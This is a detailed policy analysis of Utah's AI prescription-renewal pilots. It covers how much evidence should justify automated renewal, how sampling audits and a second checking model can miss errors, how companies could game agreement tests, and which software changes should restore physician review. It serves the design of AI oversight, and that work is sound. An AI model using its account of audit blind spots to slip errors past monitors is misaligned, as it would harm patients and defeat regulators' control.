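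Grouping drugs by what a prescriber has to check would work better. Lisinopril, enalapril, benazepril and ramipril require much the same checks, so a system's good decisions about one are decent evidence that it will handle the other three well. Good decisions about loratadine are almost no evidence about prednisone, which requires different checks.

The unit has also changed, from patients in the contract to prescriptions "filled" in the FAQ, so someone who renews three drugs in the same group may now count three times. Requests that the software refuses may not count. An overseer should count patients and include every decision the software makes.

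### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful error, meaning an approval that could injure the patient and that a careful prescriber would have stopped. The software may still make such errors. If it makes them in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence when reviewers find no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

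| Cases without a harmful error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance of missing an error that occurs once in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 82% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The true error rate may be far lower than these limits, or even zero, but an overseer has to plan for the rates that a clean record can't rule out. At 20,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 harmful renewals, and a rate of 0.24% would mean 48.

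The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the risk the state accepts when it stops requiring review before renewals are issued. After 250 clean cases, about 12 of Doctronic's next 1,000 patients could receive a harmful renewal. After 100 clean cases, about 12 of Nolla's next 400 patients could. Useful evidence justifies the risk of irritating 12 people's skin, but not of giving 12 people the wrong dose of a blood thinner. Yet Utah requires only two and a half times as many cases from Doctronic, in each group, as from Nolla.

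Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that reviewers notice every harmful error. If reviewers caught three in four errors planted to test them, 250 clean cases would count as only about 188, and the limit would rise from 1.2% to 1.6%.

Doctronic's original 250 patients were also spread across about 190 drugs, an average of only 1.3 patients per drug. If each request were equally likely to be for any of them, about 50 drugs would never come up. A few common drugs account for many of the requests, so the actual number would be higher. Nolla's eight creams and gels average about 12 patients each, which is still few but gives reviewers a chance to see every product in use.

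Ruling out a harmful error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no harmful errors. At 52 to 519 seconds per case, physicians would need 43 to 433 hours to review them. If their time costs $150 an hour, the review would cost roughly $6,500 to $65,000 for each group of drugs. A company that hopes to serve tens of thousands of patients can probably afford that for the groups that matter most.

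A rule that allows no harmful errors can reject software that meets the limit, though. Software that averages one harmful error in 3,000 cases is well within a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one. Allowing one harmful error in about 4,750 cases, or two in about 6,300, would give the same assurance. The overseer has to choose among these rules before the count begins. If it requires 3,000 clean cases, finds one error and lets the company through anyway, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 630.

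### What an agreement score can show

A score of 95% on 100 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 89% to 98%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 95%, an overseer would need agreement in all 100 cases, since even 99 agreements would leave the bottom of the range slightly below 95%. With 500 cases, 485 agreements would be enough.

The table gives the chance that software would pass each of Utah's published tests, depending on how often physicians would agree with it in the long run.

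| True agreement rate | Nolla: at least 95 of 100 | Legion: at least 246 of 250 | Legion: at least 991 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 18% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 62% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 98% | 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | Over 99% | 99% | 97% |

Nolla's test is so short that luck can affect the result. According to NDTV Profit, the company claims its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. Software with a true rate of 96% would fail the test about one time in five, and software with a true rate of 92% would pass almost one time in five. If a company with a 92% system could start a new count of 100 after each failure, it would have a 63% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The FAQ doesn't specify whether a company may start again.

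Legion's thresholds are much harder to meet by luck, but they may be too high to meet honestly. Careful physicians disagree about renewals, as Doctronic's reviewers did. If two good psychiatrists would agree on 95% of Legion's requests, software can't agree with both 99% of the time. A company facing that test would be tempted to pick lenient reviewers or show them the software's answer first, in which case high agreement would be a sign of a bad test. Reaching 95% agreement on 500 cases with the software's answer hidden from reviewers would be stronger evidence than reaching 99% on 1,000 cases with the answer in view.

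A contract also needs to define what counts as agreement. Doctronic's early results would fall short of a 95% threshold if only the first physician's judgement counted, but would meet it if either physician's approval were enough.

Nolla's ban on missed hard stops is a better safety condition than its agreement rate because it concerns the errors most likely to hurt someone. But it needs to be tested on enough patients who have a hard stop. If only five of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have another condition that should stop a prescription, software that misses 45% of such patients would still have a one in 20 chance of catching all five. The state could fix this cheaply by running the system on 300 invented patients who should all be refused. If the system missed none, its failure rate would plausibly be no higher than about 1%, at least for the kinds of patient in the test.

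### Evidence before launch or after it

Eric Bressman complained to the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The *JAMA Health Forum* analysis also flagged the limited evidence before deployment, according to TechRepublic. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that renewals often need individual judgement and can't safely be treated as low risk for automation. If so, a company should show that its software can supply that judgement before patients depend on it, much as a drug company must run trials before it sells a drug.

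The state responds that running a pilot is the way to get the data. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are for ordinary patients. A laboratory test can't settle that. Margaret Busse, who heads the state Department of Commerce, told Fortune that she hoped the pilot would show where AI can be used responsibly in "low-risk interactions" that bring down costs.

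Each is right about a different kind of evidence. Only a live service can show who uses it, how often they come back and whether they run out of tablets less often. But researchers could gather much of the evidence Bressman wants before launch, at no risk to patients. A clinic could ask people who request a renewal to answer the software's questions, while their physician decides as usual without seeing the software's recommendation. Researchers could then compare the software's decision with the physician's and with the patient's records. Invented cases would cover rare dangers, since 250 real requests may not include a single pregnant woman on lisinopril.

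Nolla did some testing of this kind before launch, on more than 10,000 cases according to its adviser. If its 96% agreement rate comes from those cases, outside physicians could have studied up to 400 disagreements before the first live patient signed up. The state could have made publishing that study a condition of the agreement.

In Doctronic's first phase, as in the clinic experiment, a physician still makes every decision, so starting it without data on renewals was a fairly small risk. Bressman's objection is much stronger against automated renewal, where a mistake reaches the patient. Utah will have data on renewals before automated renewal begins, so the dispute is about how much data is enough and the downsides of waiting for more.

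Doctronic's example of a three-week lapse in treatment, quoted in Medical Economics, is a good argument for offering the service but a much weaker one for removing the physician. Patients can also renew during the first phase, as soon as a physician approves, so removing the physician would save only the time that approval takes.

For the blood thinner apixaban, for example, a one-month lapse causes about one extra stroke or clot for every 570 patients, so a one-day wait for a physician's review would have to leave about 17,000 patients without the drug to cause one. If automated renewal made a harmful error once in 1,000 cases, 17 of those patients would receive an unsafe prescription. Not all 17 would be injured, but many of the 17,000 would also have asked for their renewal early enough that a day's wait would not leave them without the drug. A day's wait therefore seems clearly worth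 it for a blood thinner. A three-week wait would cause one extra stroke or clot for about every 810 patients, so the overseer should also limit how long the company's physicians may take.

Saving physician time is the better argument for moving from physician review to automated renewal. Reading 17,000 renewals takes between 240 and 2,450 hours, enough for about 700 to 7,300 20-minute appointments. In a state short of doctors, some of those appointments would also prevent strokes. Using that time to review loratadine renewals would be wasteful once the software has handled several hundred requests without trouble. The conditions for automated renewal should therefore be easy to meet for drugs that do little harm and stricter for others.

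### A model set of conditions

Before the first counted case, the overseer should publish how many cases are required, how many harmful errors and attempts are allowed, and whose judgement counts as agreement. If any of these is left open, a company and a friendly regulator can look at the results and then choose an interpretation under which the software passed. The required number of cases could depend on risk, roughly as follows.

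| Risk if the software wrongly renews | Examples | Harmful error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | Loratadine, azelaic acid | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Serious but usually preventable with tests | Lisinopril, levothyroxine | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Sudden and severe | Apixaban, rivaroxaban | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

These limits are judgements, and another overseer might reasonably choose 1 in 500 for lisinopril. The bottom row mainly shows that live cases alone can't justify automated renewal of a blood thinner. Few pilots will ever include 30,000 such patients, so a physician should keep approving these renewals until there is strong evidence of another kind, such as a large trial in a health system that holds the patients' records.

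A six-month minimum period would also help. A patient with a 90-day supply would normally come back at least once in that time, and the second interview may reveal a problem that the first renewal caused. Three months is probably enough for low-risk creams.

Harmful approvals and needless escalations need separate limits, because a single agreement rate would let a company offset more of one with fewer of the other. A low number of escalations should never excuse a harmful approval. Needless escalations still need a limit, because software could avoid every harmful approval by escalating every request, which would defeat the purpose of automating renewals. The overseer might allow up to 15 needless escalations per 100 requests, compared with about nine in Doctronic's early results. A company that exceeded this limit would have to adjust its software and have its results counted again.

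Results also have to be good for each group of drugs and patients, since a good average can hide poor results in one group. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises the concern in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose health can change quickly. If 25 of 250 patients are over 75 and the software makes no errors among them, its true error rate for that group could still be 11%. The company could recruit more older patients, or automate renewals for younger adults while physicians continue to approve everyone else's. The second option is easy to administer because the software already has the patient's age on record.

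Testing many groups creates a smaller statistical problem. Software that is exactly at the limit has a one in 20 chance of passing each test at 95% confidence. If nine groups were all at the limit, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would pass. The overseer should therefore be suspicious when one group passes and several similar ones fail.

The overseer should then compare the software's error rate with that of human renewals for the same drugs, since a limit of 1 in 1,000 may be stricter than ordinary practice. If clinics make any kind of error in about 5% of renewals, reviewers would need to check about 1,500 renewals each from the clinics and the software to rule out, with reasonable reliability, that the software's error rate is two percentage points higher. Checking a few hundred from each would reveal only a large difference. If ordinary practice is poor, the software shouldn't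 pass just by matching it when a simple rule, such as refusing to renew without a potassium result, would do better.

For all these counts, outside physicians, rather than the company, should rate its errors. KPCW reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee Utah's expanded programme, so the state already has some of the people it needs.

The software must also stay the same while physicians count its errors. Doctronic's contract promises "continuous system optimization", with feedback from clinical outcomes going into the AI's training. That is a sensible way to improve a product, but if the company changes the software after 2,900 cases without an error, the next 100 are the only direct evidence about the version it wants to release. The company could still fix a dangerous fault at once, and would then rerun all the saved cases and start a new count for the drugs that the fix affects.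 Freezing the software would give patients a slightly older version for some months, which is acceptable while a physician approves every renewal.

The FAQ requires only "this office's approval" for Doctronic to leave the first phase. It would be better for the joint panel of clinicians, technical experts and public members to vote on each group of drugs, and for the AI Office's director to sign the decision by name. The director should publish the results and the reasons within 30 days of the last counted case, whether the decision is yes or no. A deadline is fair to the company because, without one, a regulator who fears blame can delay a good system indefinitely without refusing it.

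## Keeping control after routine physician review ends

Once Doctronic's software has passed its first two phases, physicians will no longer read most of its renewals, before or after the pharmacy receives them. A wrong lisinopril renewal may be discovered only if it is included in a monthly sample, a pharmacist questions it, or the patient gets ill and someone connects the illness to the renewal. These checks need to work quickly, because software that makes a mistake with one patient will probably repeat it with similar patients until someone stops it.

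Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires company physicians to review 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter, and clinical outcomes once a year. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a physician, the company sends the state a monthly report, and the state can end the agreement. The contract gives no rule for choosing between 5% and 10%.

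### What a random sample misses

Suppose that ten of every 10,000 automated renewals a month are harmful errors. If physicians review a random 10% of renewals, each error has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the review misses all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). With a 5% sample, it misses all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10). These figures assume that physicians spot every error they review. If they spot three in four, the chances of missing all ten rise to 46% and 68%.

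Sampling will probably reveal a persistent fault eventually. After three months and 30 harmful errors, a 10% sample would have a 4% chance of having missed them all, and a 5% sample a 21% chance. If the fault were more common, affecting one renewal in 100, even the 5% sample would almost certainly include an example in the first month.

Physicians could find more harmful errors in the same time by concentrating on the renewals most likely to hurt someone, such as those for prednisone or for patients over 75. Suppose 10,000 renewals contain ten harmful errors, eight of them among the riskiest 1,000. If physicians read 700 of those 1,000 and a random 300 of the other 9,000, they would almost certainly find at least one error, and would find five or six on average. If they instead read 1,000 chosen at random from all 10,000, they would find one on average.

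But the overseer may be wrong about which renewals are risky. If all ten errors were among the supposedly safe renewals, this plan would have about a 71% chance of missing them all. It would make sense to shift some of the reading to any drug that produces a surprise, and to read more renewals after each software update.

Doctronic also promises that a second language model will check every interaction. This check costs little and could direct physicians to suspicious cases, but a model given the same interview may overlook the same missing blood test as the first. Physicians should also read some of the cases that the second model passes, to find out how much it misses.

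### Linking renewals to hospital and pharmacy records

If a patient bleeds internally after an apixaban renewal, the hospital has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The company must report harm it "becomes aware" of, but its contract sets no deadline for reporting it. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that renewals are safe. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported.

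Matching renewals to other records would reveal some of these cases. Utah's health department already collects hospital records and insurers' medical and pharmacy claims. A computer could search them for patients who were admitted to a hospital with bleeding or high potassium soon after a renewal, or who collected overlapping supplies of the same drug. With discharge summaries, it could also find patients who renewed a drug that a hospital had just stopped.

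Linked records can show that patients are being harmed unusually often if the increase is large. In the ARISTOTLE trial, about 2.1% of patients on apixaban had major bleeding each year, so an overseer might expect around 43 cases a year among 2,000 similar patients. Eighty-five cases would be alarming, but 47 could easily be chance, even if the software had caused four of them. A clinician would still need to read the individual files to see whether the renewals were wrong.

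Claims data also arrive months late and leave out people who pay cash, including some of the uninsured patients the pilots are meant to help. Privacy is another obstacle, because matching requires names or other identifiers, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that company reports "are not a channel for identifiable patient records". The health department could do the matching itself and send the AI Office only the counts, and an outside clinician could examine the worrying cases.

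### What pharmacists can catch

The pharmacist is usually the last professional who can stop an automated renewal before the patient takes the drug. Without the AI label, the renewal would look to the pharmacist as if the named physician had considered the case.

Drug Topics points out that pharmacists know about all the medicines they dispense to a patient. A pharmacist might also notice that a customer collecting apixaban is buying ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding, even if the customer never mentioned it to the software. But pharmacists usually can't see the latest kidney test, and under the contract they don't receive the patient's answers to the software's questions. Sending them a short summary with each renewal, including the date and result of any required test, would make the AI label much more useful.

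Even imperfect reporting would help. If pharmacists noticed and reported one harmful error in five, the chance that all ten errors in a month would go unreported would be only 11%. If physicians also reviewed a random 10% sample, the chance of finding none of the errors would fall to about 4%, assuming that pharmacists and physicians find errors independently.

That may be optimistic for a busy pharmacy, and the contract provides no payment for the extra work. The state's FAQ says the pilots should change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so officials shouldn't count on pharmacists to replace the physicians who used to read every case.

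A pharmacist who doubts a renewal also needs a quick answer from a prescriber because, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes, pharmacists generally can't renew prescriptions themselves. Doctronic must provide a direct line to a licensed professional, but its contract sets no response time and sends the pharmacist's concern to the company rather than the state. Copying each safety concern to the AI Office would let officials notice when several pharmacies report the same problem.

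### Requests for a human, complaints and reports

The state promises in its FAQ that patients "in any active pilot" who ask for a physician will get a free telehealth consultation, day or night, but the promise appears in the part about Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. Doctronic's contract specifies no price or hours for a human review, and a patient who chose a $4 renewal may not pay $39 to ask about a headache. The state should therefore add free consultations at any hour to Doctronic's contract.

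Filing a complaint is harder than it should be. Under the FAQ, general concerns go to the AI Office, complaints about a practitioner go to the Licensing Division, and complaints about deceptive business practices go to the Division of Consumer Protection. A patient injured by an automated renewal can't be expected to know whether a physician, the software or a misleading web page was to blame. The three agencies could share one complaint form.

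Doctronic's monthly reports also include complaints and excerpts from randomly chosen cases. The AI Office says it verifies the important figures. Once physicians stop reading every case, the reported agreement rate covers only the sample. Doctronic should therefore report how it chose the sample, which software version handled each case, and how many harmful errors physicians found.

### Which changes should bring back physician review

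TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who wrote the *JAMA Health Forum* article, warned of "scope creep." She was concerned that vendors could substantially change a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Under its contract, Doctronic can't add a drug without changing the agreed formulary. But the contract doesn't list any software updates that would bring back physician review before prescriptions are issued, even though it promises regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings.

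The FDA has a more developed method for medical devices. Congress authorised it in 2022, and the agency finalised guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer may submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each one, the results the new version must achieve, and the new risks the changes may bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. A change outside the plan usually needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

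The agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's pilot, according to the Associated Press, but the state could still use the same method. Its contract already requires Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the AI Office sets, so the office could demand such a plan without new legislation. The plan might sort changes roughly as follows.

| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Page layout or spelling | The company lists it in the monthly report |
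| Updated guideline or drug database | The company reruns saved cases, and physicians read every decision that changes |
| New, reworded or dropped medical question | The drugs it concerns return to review before issue |
| Looser escalation trigger | The overseer must approve it, and the affected drugs return to review before issue |
| New or retrained language model | Every drug returns to review before issue |
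| New drug or type of patient | Only the addition starts with review before issue |

A new language model needs the broadest review because it could change how the software handles every drug. Doctronic may not always be able to avoid changing models, since suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. If it relies on an outside supplier, the contract should guarantee enough notice to test the replacement.

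Doctronic could fairly object that repeating thousands of physician reviews after each new model would discourage improvements. To reduce that work, the company could run the old and new versions on 10,000 saved interviews and have physicians read only the cases where the outputs differ. If 200 cases differed, the review would take between 3 and 29 hours at the earlier estimate of 52 to 519 seconds per case. Good results could justify a shorter period of review before issue, especially for drugs such as loratadine.

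However, saved interviews can't show how patients will respond to different questions. If the new version asks "Have you had any kidney problems?" and the old one asked for a list of recent diagnoses, the company needs answers from live patients. Saved interviews also won't reveal a mistake that both versions make.

Urgent safety fixes need an exception. If the software fails to account for pregnancy, for example, the company should fix it immediately and have physicians approve the affected renewals while it tests the fix.

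### When to suspend automated renewal

Utah has stricter rules for software that may start a treatment. According to the state's FAQ, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. After such a report, humans must again review every case. Doctronic's signed contract has no such rule, although the state can demand a plan to fix a breach or end the agreement.

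Returning to physician review is usually a better first response than ending the agreement, because patients can keep renewing while the overseer investigates. It would make sense to require this after any of the following:

- a death or serious injury that a renewal may have contributed to;
- a renewal that a hard stop should have prevented;
- a prescription for the wrong person or for a drug outside the formulary;
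- the loss of essential data, such as pharmacy records;
- an important software change that the company did not declare;
- an audit that contradicts the company's safety figures.

The overseer should suspend automation only for the drugs a fault could affect. If the software renews lisinopril for a pregnant woman, the overseer should immediately suspend automation for lisinopril and similar drugs, and for all other drugs if their hard stops share the same code. A failure of identity checks affects every drug, so the overseer should suspend all automated renewals.

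When a patient is admitted to hospital, an outside clinician should quickly decide whether the renewed drug might be involved. Suspending automation after every admission would be unworkable, because 10,000 patients would have about 80 admissions a month at the American average of about one per ten people a year. After a suspicious death, the overseer should suspend automation before investigating.

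The company must also have enough physicians to resume reviewing renewals. Reviewing 10,000 renewals takes between 144 and 1,442 hours, or a month of work for roughly one to ten full-time physicians. Doctronic's proposal mentions more than 100 physicians in Utah, but they may be busy with video visits. If the company can't find enough of them within a day or two, officials may hesitate to suspend the software because patients would run out of drugs. The AI Office should test this capacity before automation begins and every year afterward.

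### Who answers for harm

Suppose the software renews lisinopril for a man with undiagnosed kidney disease, and high potassium gives him a dangerous heart rhythm. He may have a claim against several people or companies, but state discipline works differently for each.

| Party | Could the patient sue? | Could the state discipline them? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Yes; the contract preserves his legal remedies | Not for the authorised renewal if the company followed the contract |
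| Named prescriber | Yes, though fault may be hard to prove | Only in limited circumstances |
| Pharmacist | Yes, if the pharmacist was careless | Yes; Doctronic's waiver doesn't cover outside pharmacists |
| Original prescriber | Yes, but probably with little chance if the doctor didn't know | Yes, for the doctor's own conduct |
| State of Utah | Unlikely to succeed, because the law disclaims responsibility | Not applicable |

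Doctronic has also agreed to indemnify the AI Office and the Licensing Division, so it must cover claims against them that arise from its work under the waiver. This protects taxpayers, provided the company can pay, and few states would run such pilots if they had to pay for every injury. But it also means careless oversight would cost the two agencies little money, which is another reason to publish the results and let outsiders examine the oversight.

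Named prescribers may lose their limited protection from state discipline if they phone a patient or talk to a pharmacist, because the clause rules out direct contact with patients and with any "other health care provider". Doctronic could send pharmacists' calls to a different physician, but amending the clause would be better because nobody would then have a reason to avoid the pharmacist.

This relief is also in tension with the state's statement in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". The written standards may be the same, but the Licensing Division has agreed not to enforce some of them against these physicians.

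The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Mello told the programme that it is unclear whether the company behind the AI will have the same responsibility. Courts have not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

A court might treat the renewal as medical care and ask whether it met the standard of a reasonably careful clinician. It would then have to decide whether the named physician was negligent in approving a protocol that lets software renew a prescription without a recent potassium test. The court might instead treat the software as a product and ask whether its design was defective. Courts have often hesitated to call software a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI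 chatbot to proceed.

The choice could affect how much the patient receives. Utah generally caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases at $450,000, but it is unclear whether a software company could benefit from that cap. A court might also reduce the award if the patient had concealed an important symptom, though it would be harder to blame him for not disclosing a disease he didn't know about.

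Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the policy holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician, but courts decide the legal standard, and neither account gives the policy's limits or exclusions. The state's FAQ says companies must carry insurance for AI-related harm or insure themselves. Doctronic's October 2025 contract does not include this requirement, so it may come from a later change.

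Self-insurance is risky for patients if the company is young and might fail. Ordinary malpractice insurance can also leave a gap, because many American policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Utah patients generally have two years to sue after discovering an injury, but no more than four years after it occurred. The state should require coverage that lasts at least four years after a pilot closes.

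### The original prescriber

The doctor who first prescribed the lisinopril may not know about the renewal. They probably wouldn't be responsible for a decision they neither made nor approved, although they remain responsible for their own care of the patient. Their responsibility for the renewal is less clear if a notice of it appears in their record system and they don't read it.

If the doctor was relying on the expiry date to bring the patient in for a blood test, an automated renewal defeats that plan. Doctronic could prevent some of these cases by notifying the doctor, whose details it already gets when it verifies the old prescription. The notice should make clear that Doctronic is responsible for the renewal and give the doctor an easy way to object.

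Physicians can't opt out of the service altogether, but it would be reasonable to let them block individual renewals. A doctor could mark a prescription "do not renew before potassium test", and the software would not renew it until the test was done. Some doctors might use such notes to protect their appointment income, so each note should include a clinical reason and an expiry date. Patients who can't get an appointment could ask one of Doctronic's physicians to arrange the test.

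### Extending the waiver or ending it

Under Doctronic's contract, any request for an extension was due by 24 September 2026, 30 days before the end of the first year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for an annual report from companies by the end of the eleventh month, which is about the same date. The report should cover safety, public health benefits and lessons learned, and companies can use it to request an extension or a change in the law.

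That timetable leaves little evidence about automation, since physicians approved every renewal for at least the first seven months. Officials could justify extending the trial, but they couldn't infer from those months that the software is safe without physicians. An extension should therefore leave each group of drugs in its current phase.

Current Utah law allows a second extension, but the parties would have to amend the contract to use it, and the company has no right to either extension. The waiver power itself may not be permanent. Counsel Stack's *Utah § 13-72-305* (2024) shows that lawmakers attached a sunset provision to the original extension section, which they have since amended and renumbered.

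If the state terminates Doctronic's agreement early, the protection ends as soon as the company receives notice. The contract has no wind-down period and doesn't address renewals already waiting at a pharmacy. The state should let pharmacists dispense those renewals unless it ended the pilot for safety reasons, and should require the company to tell patients immediately how to reach a physician.

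Repeated extensions can't turn a pilot into permanent law. In 2026, the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* added another kind of contract, the joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how an existing law applies to AI and has the same time limits.

### What the legislature would have to decide

The AI Office's yearly report to legislators is due before 30 November. Utah's regular session begins in January and lasts 45 days, so lawmakers have little time to turn a complicated report into a prescribing law.

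The Utah Department of Commerce describes each pilot agreement as a test of whether one company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". A permanent law would be broader, because it would have to let other companies qualify, including some with weaker software or no physicians in Utah. It should set out who approves each system and drug, who can suspend them, what data the overseer receives, and how much insurance each company must carry. It should also say whether the named physician, the company or both are legally responsible for a renewal that no human reviewed.

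The State of Utah has suggested four models to the Medical Licensing Board. In the first, AI could work in collaboration with a physician, much as some other clinicians do. In the second, it could receive something like a physician's licence after FDA evaluation and a supervised "digital residency". The third relies on structured clinical trials, and the fourth on monitoring the software throughout its life. These models could be combined. Collaboration with a physician helps settle who is responsible but doesn't reveal whether an update made the software worse. Lifelong monitoring can reveal that, but it doesn't help settle who is responsible.

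Two advocacy groups have already drafted bills. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, drafted by ALEC, which writes model laws for state legislators, would create an advisory board on autonomous clinical practice within the licensing division. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would define liability, insurance and billing rules so that investors know what to expect. It would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do, to prevent professions from shielding themselves from competition.

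Clear liability and insurance rules would help patients as much as investors. Requiring a supermajority to exclude a drug from the list is a bad idea for safety. If that meant five votes on a seven-member board, three members could keep flecainide on the list even if the other four voted to remove it after seeing evidence of deaths. A simple majority should be enough to keep a dangerous drug off the list, and recusal and written reasons would still limit professional self-interest.
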